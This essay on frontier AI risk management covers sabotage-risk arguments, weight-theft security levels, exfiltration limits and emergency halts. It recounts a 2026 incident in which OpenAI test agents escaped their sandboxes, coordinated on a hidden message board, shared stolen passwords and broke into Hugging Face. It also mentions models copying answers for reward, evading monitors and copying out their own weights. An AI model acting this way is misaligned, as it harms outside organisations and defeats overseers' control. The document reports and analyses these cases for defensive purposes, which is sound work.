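Anthropic tests for related behaviour in a sandbox that it weakens on purpose. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The fall from 39% is a real improvement in any test of reasonable size, but a developer would need about 120,000 runs of each model to reliably detect the difference between 3.1% and 3.3%. The 3.1%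 figure also does not give the failure rate in everyday work, where the sandbox should be stronger.

All these calculations assume that a model misbehaves at a steady rate. A model that hid its aims, or that behaved well because it suspected a test, would have a clean record until it misbehaved when the stakes were high. More runs can't rule this out, so a developer also needs an argument about the model's aims and what it could do without being caught or stopped.

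### Anthropic's case against sabotage

The report on Opus 4.6 is a detailed public example of such an argument. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, on its own initiative and in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The definition includes damage done by mistake. The report leaves out harm that stems mainly from people's bad intentions.

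Anthropic's main concern is "coherent misaligned goals", meaning dangerous aims that a model pursues across many different situations while trying to keep them hidden. It makes four claims:

1. Its training is unlikely to produce such goals. Anthropic had used and sold a similar model, Opus 4.5, without seeing warning signs. It also had Opus 4.5 rate every training environment for whether it might encourage a model to seek power, and no rating exceeded 18 out of 100. When its researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models, small changes to the normal process did not readily make them consistent or subtle.
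2. Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. They included simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of pilot use and tests by outsiders.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests. The evidence includes its unreliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to commit sabotage and conceal its reasoning, and exercises with models that researchers had made misaligned on purpose.
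4. Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down and to carry out long, complex plans. It would therefore struggle to do ambitious harm under Anthropic's security and monitoring.

Anthropic acknowledges that no single claim is enough, but each covers some of the gaps in the others. The third claim matters, for example, because the tests might miss a well-hidden goal. Anthropic then considers eight pathways to catastrophe. Six start from its own systems: doing poor safety research without being noticed, sabotaging particular safety projects, planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, escaping to outside computers, and running an unauthorised copy inside the company. The other two involve sabotage at other AI developers and in governments. Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible".

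A model might pursue a dangerous goal only in narrow circumstances and behave normally everywhere else. Anthropic calls its case against this possibility "somewhat weaker", because it depends on which scenarios the testers tried, and relies on safeguards to manage the remaining risk. AISI's experiment with Astra illustrates the difficulty of testing for such behavior, since omitting one line from the instructions raised the rate of attacks thirtyfold.

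A more serious weakness in the long run is that the third and fourth claims depend on the model's limitations. They become less convincing as the model becomes more capable, even if its behaviour stays the same. AISI finds that frontier models' reasoning is becoming harder to oversee, so a developer can use reassuring written reasoning as supporting evidence, but its case should no longer depend on it. The first claim is limited too, because, as Anthropic points out, experience with one model supports conclusions only about a successor with similar training and abilities. Even when each model closely resembles its predecessor, small changes can accumulate until the latest model is very different from the first.

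Anthropic has also changed how it uses its models. In the report, it considers harm of this kind very unlikely if people closely review everything a model does, but "highly plausible" if models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight. Claude has since come to lead about a quarter of the company's research and development. It still works under supervision, but the company has moved some way from the first case towards the second.

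METR read Anthropic's sabotage risk report without redactions. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found that the evidence was generally represented clearly but that more analysis would help in places. METR later reviewed a revised version of the report that Anthropic sent it on 3 March.

Timing is a larger problem than presentation. Anthropic published the report shortly after it launched Opus 4.6, when its staff were already using the model heavily. An argument published that late can inform the public, but it can't prevent internal use from starting. The risk report that Delaney and colleagues propose for internal use would come early enough to affect whether that use begins.

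Anthropic has since moved to periodic risk reports on all its deployed models. The sabotage assessment in its February report also covers other models, including a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. This is useful because an assessment of the public model may not hold for a less restricted variant that employees use. In November, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as "low". If that rating uses the same scale as "very low but not negligible", Anthropic has become somewhat less confident.

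### A sufficient internal-use review

A review should begin by describing exactly what the company is approving. This includes the model version, the safeguards it will run without, and everything it will be able to access, such as code, passwords, training systems and the tests that will be used to evaluate it or its successor. A model that is safe enough to fix bugs in a sandbox may be too risky to maintain the monitoring software.

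The company then needs to decide how many serious failures it could tolerate. Suppose it expects a million agent tasks a month and will accept at most ten serious unauthorised actions that nobody notices. If the model has no such failures in 3,000 varied and independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a month. Monitoring would have to catch 99% of them to stay within the limit. If monitoring catches only 90%, the company needs about 30,000 clean runs to meet the same limit. These figures are optimistic, because the failures that testers miss may also be the ones that monitors miss. But to calculate them, the company has to state how much it is relying on the model's good behaviour and how much on catching bad behaviour.

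For each behavioural test, the review should give the number of runs, the number of distinct scenarios and the highest failure rate consistent with the result. It should also describe each failure, since a security team can learn more from 34 incident descriptions than from a rate of 0.063%. Developers can use known failures to test new safeguards too. After one of its models took misaligned actions during internal deployment, OpenAI replayed a small set of those cases with new safeguards and caught considerably more of the actions.

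The company should next make a safety argument for each way the model could do serious damage. For every claim in these arguments, it should write down what observation would lead it to abandon the claim. If an argument assumes that the model can't carry out long plans in secret, for instance, the company should specify which result on a test of that ability would lead it to reopen the review.

The company should also report what share of the model's work it monitors, and list every exception with a reason. A policy of monitoring all tool use gives little assurance if one research group is exempt for its largest experiment.

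Approval should at first cover only limited use, with a date for deciding whether to extend it. The approval should lapse when the model goes through substantial new training, or when someone gives it access to a system the review did not consider.

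## How well must model weights be protected from theft?

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the copy without the developer's safeguards against misuse or limits on internal use, just like someone who downloads a model with public weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, compared the cost of building a model with the cost of using a stolen one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (short pieces of text). RAND also pointed to earlier leaks of model weights from Meta and the French company Mistral. At least one of the leaked models had been among the most capable of its time.

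### Five attackers, five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and governments, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Some take little skill, such as using a $180 USB cable to gain remote control of a computer. Others include phishing for passwords, blackmailing an engineer, getting a spy hired, tampering with equipment before delivery, and armed break-ins. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and, for each class, described a security level (SL) that would probably stop it. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

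SL1 stops amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack thousands of targets at random. It requires regular software updates, multifactor authentication and access logs. A company gets much of this by using modern products and a good cloud provider.

SL2 stops most professional hackers, as long as they make only a moderate effort or haven't singled the company out. To reach SL2, the company keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, manages the encryption keys centrally, and pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. These measures aren't unusual, but the company has to apply them everywhere. A co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit preparing for the highest level, said in the May 2025 talk *Security* that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

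A company at security level 3 (SL3) can keep criminal syndicates, industrial spies and its own employees from stealing model weights. Only a few people may work with the weights, through a narrow software interface that lets them use the model without copying it. The company also plants decoys and has two independent layers of security in case one fails. RAND groups insiders with criminal groups because defending against either costs about the same. The defences also overlap, since a criminal who takes over an engineer's laptop has the engineer's access.

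SL4 stops the routine operations of leading state agencies, which can carry out more than a hundred a year. At this level the company no longer relies on software alone for its most important barriers. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing shields the weights from the rest of the machine while a chip is using them. The company also vets its investors, occasionally tests employees' integrity and has four independent layers of security.

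SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few top-priority operations by the most capable states. The weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. Nobody works near the weights unsupervised, and eight independent layers of security protect them. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

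The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore much harder to assess than a claim to have reached SL2. Strength in one area also doesn't make up for a gap in another, since one forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server can defeat the whole security programme.

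### What SL5 would take

The SL5 Task Force has since turned RAND's outline into a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion. In its design, the network for developing models has no outside connections and contains "weight enclaves" that hold the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only approved, signed code, and a physical device limits how fast data can leave.

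Some of this may prove unworkable. Training one model across several sites could require staff to carry encrypted drives between enclaves, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge might rule out such training. They also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, which take years to develop. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

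Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, wants the US government to build them with industry, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and loses ground to rivals if it alone pays for protection. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that the data centres now being built are not on track to resist advanced state attackers.

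It would be easier to begin with facilities that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes such facilities at SL5 and concludes that proven technology is enough to build them today. They would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Because their software would be fixed and their connections limited, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This is compatible with RAND's pessimism in 2024, because a finished model needs far fewer people and connections than one that researchers are still changing.

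Anthropic has been testing how extreme security would affect its own work. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to focus on general hardening, and that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but had done little on the corresponding physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

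Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could do this as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the task force expects SL5 to be available. A company that reaches this point on that schedule will have to protect the model with weaker security or hold it back.

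### A thief's route through Anthropic's defences

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of its security. It described its plans in October 2024, reported more than 100 new controls in May 2025, and listed the most notable ones again in February 2026. Following an imaginary outside attacker is the easiest way to see how the controls fit together.

The attacker first emails malware to an employee. Anthropic's devices run only approved software, so the malware doesn't start. A fake login page also fails, because staff sign in with a physical key that works only on the real site. If the attacker steals a login token anyway, Anthropic's systems reject sensitive requests from unapproved devices or network locations. Privileged cloud sessions expire after an hour.

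Even if an attacker gains control of an employee's account, reaching the weights at Anthropic requires a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also divides its network into segments, so breaking into one system doesn't open the rest. Its 2024 plan added limits on what each employee can access, with several clearance levels and role-based permissions that also cover training techniques.

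An attacker could hide malicious code in outside software that Anthropic uses. To guard against this, the company scans packages, checks records of their origin and requires extra review of some code changes. Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights, which no honest employee would have a reason to touch, so any access to them would be suspicious. It also planned to search its premises regularly for intruders and listening devices.

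In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just above the 5% minimum in its standard. Anthropic was also still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, which attackers look for. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think the errors posed significant risks at that model's level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

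### The insiders left out

On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating these protections, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers the protections had to stop. Its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access, so the word is misleading. It covers any employee who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Critics objected that the standard no longer required protection against the people best placed to steal the weights, and that Anthropic had relaxed it just before having to meet it. The definition of an insider also covers only Anthropic's own employees, but Claude runs in other companies' data centres too. Critics questioned whether Anthropic protected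 the weights from people working there as the standard required. Anthropic does require these companies to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders.

The first objection is strong. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and RAND's SL3 covers them. A standard that leaves out employees with access to the weights therefore falls short of SL3, even if it stops criminals. Anthropic did change the text openly, and two-person approval still makes theft harder for an employee acting alone. But in February 2026 it still excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, and acknowledged that stopping them would take more investment than it had made.

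Better monitoring would help prevent theft by insiders. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the company's report, points out that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and by models. Many of the barriers to insider theft would also hinder a model that tried to copy out its own weights, since it would be an insider too.

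### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". The announcement did not specify which attackers the protections should stop. Encryption protects weights from a thief who takes a disk, for example, but not from an employee whose job includes decrypting them.

Nevo criticised OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks of early 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, which would leave those models exposed to criminal syndicates and insiders. In Nevo's judgement, OpenAI didn't commit to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI's framework does list security practices, but outsiders can't tell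 from the list which attackers the company expects to keep out.

OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the SL5 draft. Their involvement shows interest at a senior level but doesn't commit any of the companies to the standard. Anthropic already names the class of attacker it is prepared for, which reveals much less than the details of its defences would.

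### A limit on outgoing data

Because model weights are large, a company can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave the place that holds them. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the company limits total outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second. Copying them out would take at least 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Without the limit, a fast connection could move them in minutes.

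The limit is useful only if someone notices the theft in time to stop it. A theft that began at six on a Friday evening would finish at about half past two on Sunday afternoon, so the company needs people who can cut the connection at the weekend. A thief can shorten the transfer by first storing each weight less precisely, though this makes the model somewhat less capable. Reducing each weight from 16 bits to four cuts the time to a quarter.

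| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights (2 terabytes) | Compressed copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

The cap has to apply to the total data leaving by all routes. If ten sites hold copies and each has its own 100-megabit limit, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in under four and a half hours. A patient thief might use only a small part of the allowance and hide the transfer among legitimate traffic. In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being detected.

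Other thefts bypass the limit. An employee can carry two terabytes out of the building on a pocket-sized drive, and an administrator may be able to raise the cap. Through distillation, a rival can train its own model on the original's answers without touching the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports a middle position. A cap gives a company time, which helps a great deal if the company has good detection but very little otherwise.

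### Stealing the method

A bandwidth limit does not protect research secrets, because a valuable training technique may fit on one page. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list 44 ways to obtain such secrets. Staff can give them away in a casual conversation, at a conference or by leaving a screen visible. In March 2026, researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files, including a draft announcement, exposed by mistake at public web addresses (Digital Watch, *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*). The files did not include weights, but the same kind of mistake could expose a research document.

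Better methods greatly reduce the computing power needed to build a model. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company that stole two years of improvements would need only an eighth as much computing power to reach the same performance. It would still need data, chips and skilled staff, so stolen methods are less immediately dangerous than stolen weights. But they could help the thief build its next model, and the original developer's safeguards would not apply to that model.

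The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means that few people know the whole method and each learns only what the job requires. This will probably slow a company's progress, because researchers find errors and new ideas by reading each other's code and talking about failed experiments. The first three of the five security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose are compatible with ordinary corporate life, but the top two could involve isolated offices and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

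A company can protect different assets at different security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. That seems a sensible compromise for most research, since tight control of weights interrupts fewer people than tight control of methods. A technique that would let others produce a dangerous model cheaply should have stricter protection.

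### When criminals can find unknown flaws

RAND based its security levels on the assumption that large stocks of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, belong mainly to states. Anthropic made a similar assumption in its 2025 standard. The standard does not cover about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and could build new attacks from zero-days, and it treats other criminals as less capable. Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser casts doubt on these assumptions, because anyone who obtained a similar model without its safeguards would gain an ability that used to require a large team of specialists.

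These models are also more attractive to steal. In 2025, Anthropic left targeted state attacks out of its standard, explaining that it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to a state's ability to do harm. That was reasonable for a model whose main danger was helping novices make known weapons, but it is much less convincing for one that can find flaws in critical software, a capability any intelligence agency would want. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names well-resourced states among the likely attackers of model weights.

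Defenders benefit from AI as well. A developer has its newest model before anyone else and can use it to search its own systems for flaws. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new tools faster than defenders, who have to test and approve every change. AI gives less help with bribing an engineer or entering a guarded building, so it doesn't give a criminal gang all the capabilities of an intelligence agency.

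On balance, the level of security needed has risen. The measures RAND assigned to SL3 in 2024 may no longer stop the criminals they were meant for, and a model like Astra gives states a strong reason to attack. A developer of such a model should aim for at least SL4 and prioritize hardware barriers and independent layers of defense that still work when an attacker knows about an unreported flaw.

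### Evidence that a level has been reached

Anthropic holds several security certifications that required audits, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Such audits give useful evidence that a company has certain controls and follows its procedures, but they don't show that the controls would stop a capable attacker. Guidance specific to AI facilities is still developing. The US standards agency NIST released its first public draft in the summer of 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

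Penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, come closer to showing whether an attacker could steal the weights. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to act as a malicious employee. For SL4, the testers should have experience with intelligence agencies and repeatedly try to get the weights out. Private testers can't fully imitate a top state, so a company tested only by them has little basis for claiming SL5. To address this, Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which US agencies attack the most important AI systems with zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' passwords.

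A developer's ability to detect intrusions should be tested separately. In April 2026, an outsider warned Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get unauthorised access to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took any weights. But the access had been open for several weeks. With a limit of 100 megabits per second, a thief who went undetected for three weeks could take eleven full copies of a two-terabyte set of weights. The limit would have to be below 9 megabits per second to prevent even one full copy from leaving in that time.

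A company can measure this directly, without warning its security staff. It can create a dummy file as large as the weights, give a tester an ordinary researcher's credentials, and let the tester try to move the file out. It can then report how much of the file left before someone stopped the transfer. If the company decides beforehand that a tenth is too much, its staff have about four and a half hours to stop the transfer under the 100-megabit limit, even at night or on a public holiday.

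## Can the company detect an emergency and stop?

Cutting off a theft in progress is one case of a broader ability. A developer may also need to stop a training run, a test or thousands of working agents, at any hour and often before anyone understands what has gone wrong. This takes six things:

1. Signals, which include alerts from security tools, monitors that read a model's reasoning, and staff who report something odd.
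2. Escalation rules, which determine who hears about a signal, how quickly, and what happens if nobody can explain it.
3. Authority, meaning people on call who can halt work without the consent of whoever wants it finished.
4. A technical means of halting that reaches every running copy of a model.
5. Notice to any outsiders the emergency affects.
6. Conditions for restarting, including who has to approve it.

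METR found halting clauses in most safety frameworks, but these do little to cover emergencies because they depend on a model's capabilities, whereas an emergency starts with a model's actions. For example, OpenAI's rule on halting development did not apply to the two models in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had not rated either of them as Critical.

### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI later used for its honeypot test, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, in sandboxes meant to block internet access. In July 2026, agents taking this test got online anyway, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into its systems to look for them. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

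| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents in a shared internal software store, which grew into a message board | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store during a hacking test | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test did not have to stop |
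| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, found the intrusion and rebuilt the store |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
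| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and informed the company |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. Dubach counted 17,613 actions by adding up the daily totals in Hugging Face's account. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, also describes a hack that agents coordinated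 over several days on an unsanctioned message board. The board let agents in separate tests share passwords and techniques, so each could build on what the others had found.

### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company had enough signals, but the people who saw them did not pass on what they knew. On-call staff who investigated on 27 June recognised that agents were using the store as a message board, but eight days later the leaders responsible for the outage response did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings, and says that some of them should have led to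 an earlier response.

The decision of 27 June is understandable, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking and suspicious network traffic from one can look normal. But these agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure instead of their assigned target. Looking for signs of malice would not have worked better, since Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Staff need a rule based on which boundary an agent has crossed, whatever its apparent purpose. OpenAI has said it will write triggers of this kind, covering attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another organisation's security.

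Staff handled the security work competently on 5 and 6 July. They took the store offline, preserved the evidence, revoked passwords, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to its manufacturer. But they treated the problem as a fault in the store, when much of the cause was in the models. The main research model had been in training while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs that produced this model. Rebuilding the store erased the messages but did not change the model's tendencies. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the new store went online.

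A halt in late May could have achieved more than one in July, because it could have interrupted the training that was reinforcing this behaviour.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the incident is an easy test for them. An earlier page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. Staff received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue.

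### From alert to halt

The most important change since then is that OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The system now pages safety, security and research staff about these alerts at any hour, and the people who receive the page can end the experiment themselves. OpenAI was also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

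A smaller case suggests that the human decision is the slowest step. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours, so nearly nine-tenths of the total delay came after the review began. This delay did not necessarily break the 30-minute rule, which covers only the most severe alerts, but it is a long time for an agent to keep running under review.

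In November, OpenAI introduced a faster way to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research work with models and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), Control Room marks the job as stopped, and the software that runs the model rejects the job's next request for output, so a monitor or member of staff doesn't have to find and shut down each machine. The delay occurs because stored permissions take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

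Control Room also "fails closed", meaning that the models stop if it breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. An agent that disabled it would therefore stop itself. This protection covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

Under OpenAI's targets, an alert goes out within 30 minutes after monitoring detects worrying activity, staff decide what to do within another 30 minutes, and the halt takes 35 seconds, for a total of about an hour. In the Hugging Face attack, that would have been too slow to prevent the first leak of passwords, which came three minutes after the agents uploaded the file that caused it, but soon enough to prevent most of the 13-hour spread that followed. Because the halt takes up so little of the hour, OpenAI has much more to gain from faster decisions than from a faster halt.

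Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what the model has already done, so a complete halt includes cleanup, which takes much longer than 35 seconds. During the incident, agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, and it could have kept running after the agents stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's store and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages.

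A company also has to know which models it is running. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version that was still in use. A central register like Control Room should make such omissions less likely, provided no team can run a model outside it.

Developers need a separate way to stop released models, because stopping them affects customers. OpenAI monitors Astra's work for customers and can pause a task that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may then be able to review the action and continue, but in software that connects to Astra directly, the task stops. OpenAI accepts that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially when an agent runs for a long time. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June showed that a company can also withdraw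 a released model from everyone.

### The pause and the restart

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed. OpenAI held back its largest run until 28 August and some smaller experiments for longer. Work on safety and alignment moved to the new, more secure environments first.

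OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no figure. Staff moved from other work to security and alignment, and engineers had to rebuild much of the research environment. Smaller training runs continued, so some of the chips set aside for the paused work may have stayed in use. The new monitoring has a continuing cost, which OpenAI does not plan to pass on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The delay was evidently bearable, since OpenAI launched Astra six days after restarting the large run.

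Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had, for the first time, paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The pause shows that the company can halt valuable training for weeks, even while its competitors keep working.

The pause is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a private warning. By the time it announced the pause, the breach was public, members of Congress had introduced a bill on shutting down AI systems, and Astra's test results had given the company a separate reason to slow down. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. An outsider can't tell whether the breach or the test results alone would have led to a pause. OpenAI did not stop in May and June, when the warnings were known only inside the company.

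Another case better shows OpenAI's willingness to act on internal evidence. The company withdrew an unreleased model from internal use for further testing after observing problems with it, as Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. An OpenAI employee described the model as well loved and acknowledged that removing it slowed the company's work. Mowshowitz welcomed the decision but found it worrying that such a step counts as good news.

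In September, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July, according to Parekh (2026) in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, which draws on reporting by Axios. A second pause makes it harder to dismiss the first as a response to one embarrassing event. But it came within a month of the large run's restart, so the conditions for restarting may not have been strict enough. They may still have been adequate for the problems OpenAI knew about in August, since a company that monitors more of its work will also find more reasons to stop.

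The summer's two restarts differ mainly in how much OpenAI had learned beforehand. In July, it resumed hacking tests two days after opening a security incident. By late August, it had investigated the causes of the agents' behavior. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the discussion. In training, the model had sometimes earned rewards for probing its surroundings or copying an answer.

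These findings led OpenAI to begin training models to recognise a broken task and stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. Repairing the software store could not have achieved these changes. A developer can't always wait for a complete explanation before restarting, but until it has one, it should assume the behaviour is likely to recur and restart only under conditions where a recurrence would do little harm.

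### Incidents at other companies

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed security incidents involving their models by 10 August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Rein groups the Hugging Face breach with incidents at Anthropic and Google. Anthropic published its own assessment of its incidents, and Google's Gemini model reportedly hacked three companies.

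In Meta's case, a model still in development got onto the internet and hacked another organisation's system because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly. A developer's emergency plan therefore has to cover its contractors. If a model runs on a tester's computers, the developer needs a number to call at night and the tester's prior agreement to stop the test when asked.

The companies reacted differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Since Anthropic had just disclosed incidents of its own, it would have to support that claim by showing what had gone wrong in each case and why it was safe to continue training while it made repairs.

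Parekh, again drawing on Axios, wrote in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. No company can investigate that many as thoroughly as OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face breach. A sensible approach is to look for the root cause whenever a model crossed an external boundary or interfered with oversight, and to sample the remaining episodes for common patterns. Minor episodes still deserve some attention, because the first message that led to the Hugging Face breach was a request for a missing file.

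METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have been observed to do. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) addresses patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. Outsiders can compare incidents only if companies record the same facts about each one. A useful record would give the times of the first sign, the first human review, the decision to stop, the actual halt and the notice to those affected. It would also state the cause and what the company changed. OpenAI's technical report contains most of this for one incident.

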